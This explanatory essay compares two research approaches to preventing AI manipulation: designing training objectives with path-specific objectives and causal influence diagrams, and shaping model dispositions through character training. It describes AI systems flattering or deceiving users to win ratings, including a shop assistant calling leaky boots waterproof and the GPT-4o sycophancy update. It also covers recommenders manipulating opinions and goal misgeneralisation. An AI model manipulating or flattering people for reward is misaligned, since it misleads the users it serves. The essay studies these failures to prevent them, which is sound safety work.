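# Preventing AI manipulation: designing the objective or shaping the model's dispositions

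## What is the disagreement about?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's reactions to their answers. Developers collect ratings or comparisons, turn them into a score, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. But people sometimes approve of answers that flatter or mislead them, so a model can learn to give such answers.

Researchers disagree about how to prevent AI manipulation. Some want to change what training rewards, so that manipulating a person never improves the score. Others want to shape the text and examples a model learns from, the character its developers give it, and the behaviour that training happens to strengthen, because they think a model's behaviour depends mainly on these. This practical disagreement rests on a theoretical one about how far anyone can predict what a trained model will do from the score its developers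 set out to increase.

### A shopping assistant

Suppose an online shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. Customers can give a thumbs-up after each conversation, and the shop uses these ratings to train the assistant further. A customer asks whether a pair of hiking boots is waterproof. The boots keep out a shower but leak in steady rain. The customer rates the conversation immediately, days before wearing the boots, so a false "yes, fully waterproof" may get a better rating than the truth. For illustration, say 60% of customers give a thumbs-up to the honest answer and 90% to the false one. Flattery could work similarly if, for example, the assistant praises a customer's eye for quality while steering them away from a cheaper pair that would meet their needs.

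Manipulation here means using deception or exploiting a weakness to influence a person's beliefs, preferences or choices in a way they would not endorse if they knew about it. The false answer about the boots is manipulation, but a frank recommendation that the customer follows is not, even though it influences the choice just as much.

Other definitions require more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four axes for defining manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition used here requires neither an incentive nor a hidden goal. If it required an incentive, removing the incentive would eliminate manipulation by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

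The boots also supply the rest of the vocabulary:

- The *reward* is the number given to a piece of behaviour during training, which sets how training strengthens or weakens that behaviour. Here it is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise.
- The *policy* is the assistant seen as a rule that maps each situation to probabilities of actions. Suppose that, asked about the boots, it gives the honest answer 98 times in 100 and the false one twice.
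- The *objective* is the quantity that training is set up to increase, in this case the expected reward. For the policy just described it comes to 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606 thumbs-ups per conversation.
- An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible value of the objective. With only these two answers to choose from, it always calls the boots waterproof and scores 0.9.
- A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, such as a tendency to mention a product's faults when a customer asks. Developers hope that a good disposition will carry over to products that never came up in training.

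Something similar to the shop's problem happened in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

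The episode is suggestive, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

### How developers make an assistant

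Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called *pretraining*. The collection often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. It has still learned a good deal about how people behave. Continuing a story well requires some model of what its characters believe and intend, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). The training text for the shop's base model will have included careful product reviewers as well as pushy salesmen and swindlers.

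The next step is *fine-tuning on examples*. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The datasets have grown quickly, from about 10,000 examples in the early InstructGPT recipe to about a million in the later open recipe Tülu 3, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The shop might use transcripts from its best human staff.

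*Character training* gives the model a stated set of values and traits, usually written down in a document called a constitution. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of a practice that AI companies already used:

1. They wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements each.
2. A second model, with the constitution in front of it, produced answers in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution, and the researchers trained it to prefer the in-character answers to its own.
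3. The model then wrote reflections on its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

A constitution for the shop might include the line "I tell customers about a product's faults, even when they would rather not hear about them."

Character training is defined more by its purpose than by a fixed stage of training. Lambert, in *Lecture 13*, stresses that it needs no new algorithms, only the usual methods applied to a model's traits and manner. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite work that applies it during pretraining, between pretraining and fine-tuning, during fine-tuning, and during reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses its constitution at several stages, partly to generate synthetic training data.

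In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from people's ratings, such as the shop's thumbs-ups, often through a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. It may also come from a test, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Real training recipes are messier than this sequence, and some alternate between fine-tuning and RL several times.

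Developers who train on human preferences usually add a brake. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so that the objective becomes

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting policy),

where the distance is a standard measure called KL divergence. A larger β, as Lambert explains, keeps the model closer to where it began. The policy that maximises this penalised objective has a simple form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

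(the answer's probability at the start) × exp(reward ÷ β).

If the assistant starts out giving the false answer about the boots 2% of the time, and the reward for each answer is its chance of a thumbs-up, the best policy under the penalty gives the false answer about 5% of the time when β = 0.3. That rises to 29% when β = 0.1 and 89% when β = 0.05.

Each strategy offers a way to lower these numbers. Designing the objective changes the rewards. If the false answer earns no more than the honest one, its share does not rise above 2%, whatever the value of β. Shaping the model's dispositions changes the starting point. If the assistant begins by giving the false answer once in 10,000 times, the share reaches only 0.2% with β = 0.1. This simplified calculation describes the optimum for one question with two possible answers, and much of the dispute is about whether real training ends up near any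 such optimum.

### Where each strategy acts

Designing the objective means working on the RL stage. The shop could stop counting thumbs-ups, or ask for the rating a month later, after the customer has worn the boots in the rain. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more general method, a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not run through a protected variable, such as the user's preferences. The shop's assistant would get credit for finding boots that suit the customer's existing tastes, but not for changing those tastes. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to specify which tastes a customer ought to have. They tested it on a simulated system that recommends articles, which is much simpler than a conversation.

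Shaping dispositions begins earlier, with the documents and examples a model learns from, and continues through RL. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude with documents about its constitution, examples of well-reasoned answers to hard ethical questions, and a varied set of RL tasks. For the shop, this would mean teaching the model to be honest about products before any thumbs-up ratings arrive, then watching which habits the ratings strengthen.

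The two strategies overlap in reinforcement learning, because a reward both defines the objective and strengthens particular behaviour. A developer that stops rewarding a model for users' thumbs-up ratings, for example, changes the objective and also stops reinforcing flattery.

### The two positions

On the *objective-centred account*, the best guide to whether a trained model will manipulate is what its objective rewards. Developers use RL because it finds high-scoring behaviour without anyone having to specify it in advance. If misleading customers raises the score, longer training and more capable models make it more likely that training will find ways to mislead them, including ways no designer thought to forbid. (Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive when an optimal policy would influence a variable as a means to higher reward.) Any honesty the developers instilled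 earlier loses the model thumbs-ups whenever it shows, so training keeps working against it. On this view, the sound approach is to ensure that manipulation isn't rewarded. A designer can try to do this without understanding the model's inner workings, which is an advantage because people can learn so little from inspecting them.

On the *disposition-centred account*, the best guide to a model's behaviour is its history: its training data, its character training and the behaviour that reward has strengthened. Reward makes some behaviour more likely during training, but the model will not necessarily come to pursue reward. Many policies could earn the same thumbs-ups in training and then differ on questions that training never covered. The policy the shop gets depends on what the model was like beforehand and what it tried during training. If the assistant rarely tells customers falsehoods,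 there are few falsehoods for the ratings to strengthen.

Marks and colleagues offer a version of this for language models. Pretraining yields a model that can simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, a developer should ask what sort of character would answer the question that way. By this reasoning, rewarding a lie about boots could make the model dishonest about other things too, since someone who lies about boots to please a customer probably tells other lies.

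### Two questions

The two accounts disagree about what predicts a trained model's behaviour. What to change in training is a separate question, and a person's answers to the two need not match. Someone may think that models drift towards whatever the objective rewards and still focus on character training, because they doubt that anyone can write an objective for open-ended conversation that doesn't reward manipulation. Someone else may think that dispositions explain nearly everything a model does and still care a great deal about rewards, because dispositions come partly from reinforced behaviour.

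So agreement on a measure can hide disagreement about its results. Suppose the shop discovers that its assistant has been misleading customers and stops training on thumbs-ups. Both camps would approve. A person who predicts from the objective expects the problem to recede as training continues, because misleading customers is no longer rewarded. A person who predicts from dispositions expects the assistant to behave much as before until further training changes it. Their forecasts also differ if the shop keeps the thumbs-ups and adds a constitution that calls for honesty. The first person expects training on the ratings to make the assistant gradually less honest. The second thinks the honesty has a fair chance of lasting, at least if it was well established before the ratings began.

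Few researchers hold either position in its pure form. Farquhar and colleagues write that removing the control incentive "is not enough to ensure safety." Their method also needs the protected variable to be stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their simulation doesn't meet this condition. Its users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted their preferences somewhat.

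The other side makes similar concessions. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good RL training, and they do not believe these methods would lower the risk of a model learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. They also want rewards to be consistent with the constitution, which is a requirement on the objective. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their picture of the Assistant is. Even people who doubt that training produces the highest-scoring policies can use those policies as a list of possible failures, and then consider whether training could plausibly have produced each one.

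## How can an objective be designed so that manipulation earns nothing?

Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which keeps manipulation from being rewarded by changing which consequences of an action count towards the reward. Penalising manipulation is the more obvious approach, but it requires someone to describe the influence to punish, which the path-specific objective avoids. The designer does need a map of the routes by which an action leads to reward, to separate the consequences that count from those that don't.

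### Mapping the routes to reward

A *causal influence diagram* is such a map. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it earns, and chance nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. If the second is a decision node, the arrow means that the system can observe the first before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

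Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Two of the chance nodes are the user's original opinions and the opinions the user holds after reading the posts. The arrows that matter here are:

- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
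- posts → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

Posts can therefore raise clicks in two ways. They can interest the user as the user already is, or they can turn the user into someone who clicks more. Some invented numbers show the difference. Say that angry posts make a calm user angry, that calm posts leave the user calm, and that the expected clicks are as follows:

| | User is calm | User is angry |
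|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 2 |
| Angry posts | 4 | 8 |

A system that maximises clicks shows angry posts and gets 8 clicks. A calm user likes angry posts slightly less than calm ones, so the angry posts get more clicks only because they change the user.

### When influence is a means to reward

An *instrumental control incentive* is the formal version of that "only because". To test for one, we remove the effect that the objective's best action has on one variable and keep its other effects. If the expected reward changes, the action was earning reward through that variable. In this example, the system still shows angry posts, but the user's opinions stay as calm posts would have left them. Clicks fall from 8 to 4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

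Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the general definition in an extended version of the 2021 paper. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

for some alternative decision d. U is the total utility, and E is its average under the optimal policy, given what the system has observed. On the left-hand side, the system's real decision still has its usual effects by every route that avoids X.

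A designer can often check for such an incentive without knowing any of the numbers. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so the two averages are equal. To show that a path is enough for the diagram to admit the incentive, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable along the path copies the one before it. The only optimal decision is 1, and resetting X to its value under 0 removes the reward.

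A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that some numbers would produce one, hence the word "admits". Suppose calm posts earned 5 clicks from calm and angry users alike, while angry posts earned 4 from calm users and 3 from angry ones. Opinions would still affect clicks, so the path would remain. But the best policy would show calm posts and earn 5 whatever the user's opinions were, so there would be no incentive to change them. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

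Side effects don't create an instrumental control incentive either. Even if every optimal policy changes a user's opinions, there is no such incentive on them if the opinions don't influence the reward. The concept was earlier called "control incentive", and according to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, "instrumental" was added to mark this distinction.

### Cutting the path

In the recommender's diagram, manipulation is rewarded through the path from posts to influenced opinions to clicks. A designer can do little about the first arrow, since posts do influence people's opinions, but can change the second by choosing what to reward. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective is a general method for doing this in situations with many steps.

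1. **Separate out the delicate state.** A part of the world is *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A user's preferences are one example, since there may be no ethical ranking of them to put into a reward. The price of an asset is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation. So is the machinery that computes the reward, because an agent that altered it might escape any punishment for doing so.
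2. **Draw the diagram over time.** Leaving preferences out of the reward formula isn't enough. Today's preferences affect what the user does tomorrow, and tomorrow's reward may depend on that.
3. **Delete the arrows that lead into the future delicate state,** both from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world. The second group has to go because an action could otherwise reach the preferences by a detour. No path now runs from the action to the preferences, so by the graphical test there can be no instrumental control incentive on them.
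4. **Choose a default action and work out what would follow from it.** The default might be a random recommendation, or one from a simple policy that the designer trusts. The preferences the user would have had after the default action are their "natural" value.
5. **Score every action as though the preferences had taken their natural value.** If a is the action, ā the default and Z(ā) the natural value of the delicate state, then

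score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The second term is the same for every action, so training can omit it. For later steps, the calculation assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy.

With calm posts as the default, the user's natural state in the table is calm. Calm posts score 5 − 5 = 0 and angry posts score 4 − 5 = −1, so the best policy now shows calm posts. The calculation no longer uses the right-hand column of the table, so two actions that differ only in their effect on the user's opinions always get the same score.

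This works only if the natural value doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. If the designer uses the preferences that the action produces, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning and the incentive to manipulate returns. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural value. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy and see how preferences develop under it, but this requires a good simulation. A designer can also use a rule for how preferences tend to drift by themselves, or assume they stay at their present value.

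A path-specific objective gives the system no reason either to change the user's preferences or to keep them constant. Carey points out that a penalty for changing preferences, by contrast, creates an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because the reward then depends on them and the system does better by holding them near the baseline. Designers sometimes want this, for instance when politically motivated creators are pushing users towards extremism and the recommender ought to resist.

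### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path.

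An ordinary optimal agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so when it scores a plan, it assumes the person is still where they are now, on the path. The short way then scores nothing, whatever the agent has done to move the person. Barging therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

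The agent can still respond to changes it has no incentive to cause. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the present value becomes "in the river" and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then used the opening. They compared the agents on a second score that included an 11-point penalty for barging, which none of the agents had been trained on.

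| Agent | Average reward | Average with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent earns less of its given reward than the ordinary agent does, as it should, because that reward didn't account for the person. A designer could have used the penalty directly in such a simple world, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write the penalty down.

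The random version also shows a limit of the objective, which gives the agent no reason to undo effects it caused by accident. After an accidental shove, the agent takes the person's new position as given and benefits from it, with no reward for pulling the person out. A recommender that had accidentally shifted someone's tastes would likewise cater to the new tastes rather than try to restore the old ones.

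### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several older ideas turn out to be versions of the same recipe, with different choices of delicate state and natural value.

The simplest design is a *frozen preference model*. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains no reward by changing the user's preferences, but it still earns reward for finding posts that suit the original ones. In the terms above, the user's preferences are the delicate state, and their natural value is their starting value.

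*Decoupled approval*, from Uesato and colleagues, protects the process that produces the feedback. The agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, sampled separately from the same policy. For the shop's assistant, this could mean giving the customer one answer and asking them to rate a different one. An answer that charms or misleads the customer may still distort the rating, but it no longer systematically benefits from that distortion. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this as a path-specific objective in which the default policy is the agent's own policy, sampled afresh.

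A system that learns its reward function from people as it operates could earn more reward by influencing what it learns. *Counterfactual rewards* protect the reward function from this by using the one the system would have learned if it had followed some default policy. The method also assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world.

These proposals share a structure, so they also rely on the same assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not acknowledge them all.

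### What the proof covers

The theorem shows that if the diagram is right, a policy that maximises the path-specific objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. Whether training produces anything close to such a policy is a separate dispute. Even with an optimal policy, safety depends on three further conditions.

**The diagram has to be right.** Someone must decide what the variables are and which of them are delicate, which is awkward for a conversational assistant. The false answer about the hiking boots gets thumbs-ups by changing what the customer believes. If the shop marks only the customer's tastes as delicate, the lie scores as well as before. If it marks beliefs as delicate too, the assistant no longer gets credit for telling customers true things they didn't know, because the score is computed as though they had learned nothing. The shop could try to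 count only the routes that run through true beliefs, but then somebody has to check the facts, which is the hard part of writing a reward in the first place.

The same machine can also have two reasonable diagrams. Carey gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, a system estimates how much reward will follow each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the real reward as the utility, a path runs from the action through the next state of the world to the reward, and there can be an instrumental control incentive on that state. If it shows the estimate as the utility, there is no such path, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. The machine behaves identically in both cases, and if influencing the world would increase the reward, the estimate already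 includes that increase.

A frozen preference model can fail if its training data come from users whom earlier posts had already changed, because its predictions will then include the benefit of changing users. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

**The designer has to be able to estimate the effects.** A user who has read the angry posts can't also show what they would have clicked on if they had stayed calm. For decisions whose effects last more than one step, experiments alone can't in general identify the path-specific effect. A simulator can run both histories, and with extra assumptions the designer may be able to infer hidden opinions from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour, as Carey notes. The designer also needs some way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult for beliefs.

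**The delicate state must be stable,** so that side effects on it do little harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but withstands any amount of random fumbling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because most people already face influences from many directions and can still think critically.

Without stability, a system can still make users angry even when it has no incentive to do so. If a calm user in the table of clicks clicked on angry posts 6 times instead of 4, the path-specific score would favour angry posts by 6 to 5. The system would then show those posts, and the user would become just as angry as under the original objective. Carey describes the same possibility with persuasive videos that a user would prefer even before the videos had changed their tastes. The online discussion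 of *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, brings out that the redesign removes the reward for influencing opinions but leaves the arrow from posts to influenced opinions in the diagram.

Stability is the most demanding of the three conditions. One harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues say stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. This weakens the approach's main attraction, that a designer could secure good behaviour by reasoning about the objective alone.

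### Which of a person's preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that any objective of this general kind is enough. In their model, a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, changes over time, and each state has its own reward function. An action can be good according to one of these functions and bad according to another, so an objective has to specify which one counts.

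One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If the objective adds up Bob's ratings at the time of each step, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and a longer run totals more, so the best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each:

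| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still change them |
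| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no effect on their preferences allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than under inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

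They place ordinary training on human ratings close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Flattery, an air of authority and hiding information can therefore all raise the ratings. If the shop asks for ratings a month later, that is final reward too. The delay helps customers judge the boots, because wearing them in the rain tests them regardless of what the assistant said. It would work less well for judging whether a customer's new taste for designer boots was an improvement, since the assistant has already changed the person giving the rating.

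Farquhar and colleagues' method is a form of natural shifts reward, an objective that uses the preferences a person would have had without the AI's influence. In an example that counts against it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He would never pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. The objective rewards the assistant for making him a poet, because he would have wanted to be one without its influence. But once Derek becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10.

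Derek's case is consistent with the theorem. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how a person's preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing, even if the change is a side effect. Derek's assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences, which change as a by-product of making him a poet, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, Derek's preferences are unstable. The two papers largely agree on the formal facts but differ on how reassuring those facts are.

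Carey calls the broader notion an *impact incentive*. It is hard to remove because, under its graphical test, a diagram admits one whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision, even if no path joins them. The posts a recommender shows affect opinions, and they must also affect its reward if it is to learn anything. So we cannot rule out an impact incentive from the diagram alone, however we redesign the reward.

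Carey's discussion also contains a partial answer to Carroll and colleagues, though it isn't presented as one. Some drift in preferences is welcome, since users discover new interests. A designer may reasonably object only to change that the system brings about as a means to reward. Where any drift would be harmful, the designer can add a penalty for it, but the penalty needs a baseline that the designer is willing to defend. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective is a strict version that forbids any effect on preferences, and in most of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

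Their examples are tiny and built to make each objective fail, so they show that failure is possible, not how often it would happen with real users. But the difficulty remains even though the designer in the model has complete knowledge of people's preferences and how they change. Their most troubling observation is that the same mathematics can describe both harmful and beneficial influence. With the same numbers but a different kind of influence, converting Bob can look like a kindness. A tutor who awakens an interest in chemistry and a feed that awakens an interest in conspiracies could have identical diagrams, and cutting the path removes the reward for both. Neither the arrows nor the numbers show which of them relies on deception or exploits a weakness.

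Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to either accept systems that are too cautious or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should count.

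## Why might a trained model not pursue the objective it was trained on?

A proof about the policy that maximises an objective helps to predict a real model's behaviour only if training produces something close to that policy. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it usually doesn't. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes reward as a tool that shapes a model's reasoning and behaviour. The resulting model need not pursue reward or behave like the policy that would earn the most of it.

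Turner mainly argues against the idea that RL produces *reward optimisers*, which he defines as agents that get a lot of reward and reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. If the shop's assistant were one, it would rather record a thumbs-up that no customer gave than help a customer who leaves no rating. Turner expects that training won't make reward a model's main goal. He also denies that a reward function ranks how good outcomes are, though he thinks most practitioners read it that way.

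Neither claim rules out manipulation. If customers give an assistant higher ratings when it calls leaky boots waterproof, it can pick up that habit without representing the rating. So Turner's premises matter more here than his conclusion, because they concern which habits training produces.

### What reward does

In Turner's first example, someone eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a step called *credit assignment*, and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were probably about seeing friends, or about the pizza shop being close by. A reward doesn't create thoughts about reward, but if the person had already been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too and moved the person a little towards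 caring about reward itself.

He makes the same point with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen what the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press again, and nothing in its history has made pressing attractive. Turner adds that a clever robot would have a reason to stay away, since a robot that came to care about the button would bin less rubbish. (The same reasoning is less comforting for an assistant that has already learned to care about pleasing customers.)

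Turner's essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. He now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which allows for the possibility that training may build new ways of thinking. He still expects training to build most easily on concepts a model already has.

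### Two replies

For the RL stage, developers usually use *policy gradient* methods. The basic formula is

∇J = E[R(a) × ∇ log π(a)].

J is the expected reward, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives answer a, and R(a) is the reward for that answer. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise a quantity fastest. E is an average over answers the model produces, so an answer it never gives contributes nothing to the update. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives a version with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and stresses that the update is "computed from the model's own actions".

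Suppose the shop's assistant has only two replies to the question about the boots. It gives the manipulative one with probability p, for a reward of 1.0, and the honest one otherwise, for a reward of 0.6. Its only parameter is the log-odds of manipulation, log(p/(1 − p)), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Leaving out the penalty, the formula gives two possible updates:

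- After a manipulative reply, the log-odds rise by η × 1.0 × (1 − p).
- After an honest reply, they fall by η × 0.6 × p.

Weighting each update by how often it happens gives an average push of

η × p(1 − p) × 0.4.

The 0.4 is the difference between the rewards. The other factor, p(1 − p), depends on what the model already does, and it is tiny when manipulation is rare. If the log-odds follow this average push, the time needed to reach p = 0.5 depends heavily on the starting point:

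| Starting chance of the manipulative reply | Steps until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 33/η |
| 1% | about 270/η |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 25,000/η |
| 1 in 100 million | about 2.5 × 10⁸/η |

With η = 0.1, an assistant that starts out manipulating 1% of the time needs about 2,700 steps to reach 50%, and one that starts at 1 in 100 million needs 2.5 billion. The optimal policy for both is to manipulate every time, but neither ever fully reaches it. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 2,700 steps, and going from 50% to 99.9% takes about 25,000.

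A rare reply takes roughly 1 ÷ (η × p × reward difference) training steps to become common, where η is the learning rate and p is the reply's initial probability. Making manipulation ten times rarer at the start therefore delays it about as much as making the reward difference ten times smaller. Designing the objective changes the reward difference, while shaping the model's dispositions changes p.

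Making the rewards for the manipulative and honest replies equal removes the push towards manipulation, whereas lowering the starting probability of manipulation does not, unless it reaches zero. But equal rewards don't reverse what the assistant has already learned. If it gives the manipulative reply 70% of the time when the rewards become equal, the push is zero on average and p stays at 0.7, apart from random drift. The honest reply needs a higher reward to bring p down. If the two original rewards are swapped, p takes about 280/η steps to fall from 70% to 1%.

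Some methods sample a group of answers to the same question and score each against the group's average. *Why2Speak* (2026) explains that a group whose answers all earn the same reward produces no update. With groups of eight, an assistant that manipulates 1% of the time will give both manipulative and non-manipulative answers in about one group in 13. If it manipulates 1 time in 100 million, it will almost never give both, and the training will have nothing to compare. The 70% habit doesn't drift under this method either, because the rewards are equal.

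Manipulation is probably easier to learn than the last row of the table suggests, because real assistants have more than two possible replies. An elaborate deception may start with a probability of 1 in 100 million, but a slight exaggeration is much more likely from the start. Training can strengthen the exaggeration first, which may make bolder versions more likely. A real model also uses the same parameters for many questions, so flattery or honesty that earns reward in conversations about boots may spread to conversations about tents.

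*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes how a model learns to earn whatever reward it can easily get. If the model can't yet solve its problems but can easily put an answer in the required box, the reward for formatting climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. A model that has read millions of conversations between people can easily flatter, so the upper rows of the table are more realistic for everyday flattery.

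### Do the convergence theorems apply?

Certain RL algorithms have been proven to converge to an optimal policy. Turner's second premise is that real training doesn't meet the conditions these proofs require, especially the conditions on exploration.

Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of how valuable each state of the world is and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, its value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent goes to take it. A person, by contrast, can foresee addiction and avoid the drug, and so never receive the reward that would have changed them. Turner also notes that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

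This means training isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum, but it doesn't show that trained models end up far from it. In a world as small as the one with the ice cream and the river, an agent can try every route many times. The shop's assistant may answer the question about the boots thousands of times a week, which is often enough to discover a simple lie. It is far less likely to discover a scheme that takes 20 conversations to work, such as gradually making a customer doubt their own judgement. The premise is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt predictions of elaborate manipulation than predictions of flattery.

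### What training selects for

Training favours models that get a lot of reward, but the resulting models may not aim at reward. Turner illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread copies of themselves, but people don't generally try to maximise the spread of their genes. For example, they use contraception. Selecting for X therefore doesn't guarantee an agent that optimises X, and anyone who claims that training on reward produces a model that optimises reward needs a further argument.

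Human evolution shows that a system need not pursue the objective it was selected for, but it doesn't show how often trained models will fail to pursue theirs. Evolution also differs from AI training in ways that matter. It selects genomes, and each brain then learns during its own lifetime. RL uses the reward to adjust the network itself at every step, so it may tie behaviour to reward more closely. People do pursue many things that went along with reproductive success, such as food, sex and status. If models resemble people in this respect, an assistant trained on ratings may come to seek agreement and praise.

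Turner's third premise concerns the things that accompany reward in training. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so the rewards don't favour an agent that pursues reward over one that pursues red objects.

Researchers have seen this kind of substitution and call it *goal misgeneralisation*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as deployed agents pursuing goals that conflict with those encoded in the training objective. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

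A thumbs-up also coincides with many other things. A customer who gives one has usually received a useful, confident answer and come away feeling good. Turner uses the premise that reward coincides with other things to argue against expecting trained models to be reward optimisers, and it works well for that. It is much less reassuring about manipulation, because an assistant that aims to make customers feel good will flatter them whether or not it cares about ratings.

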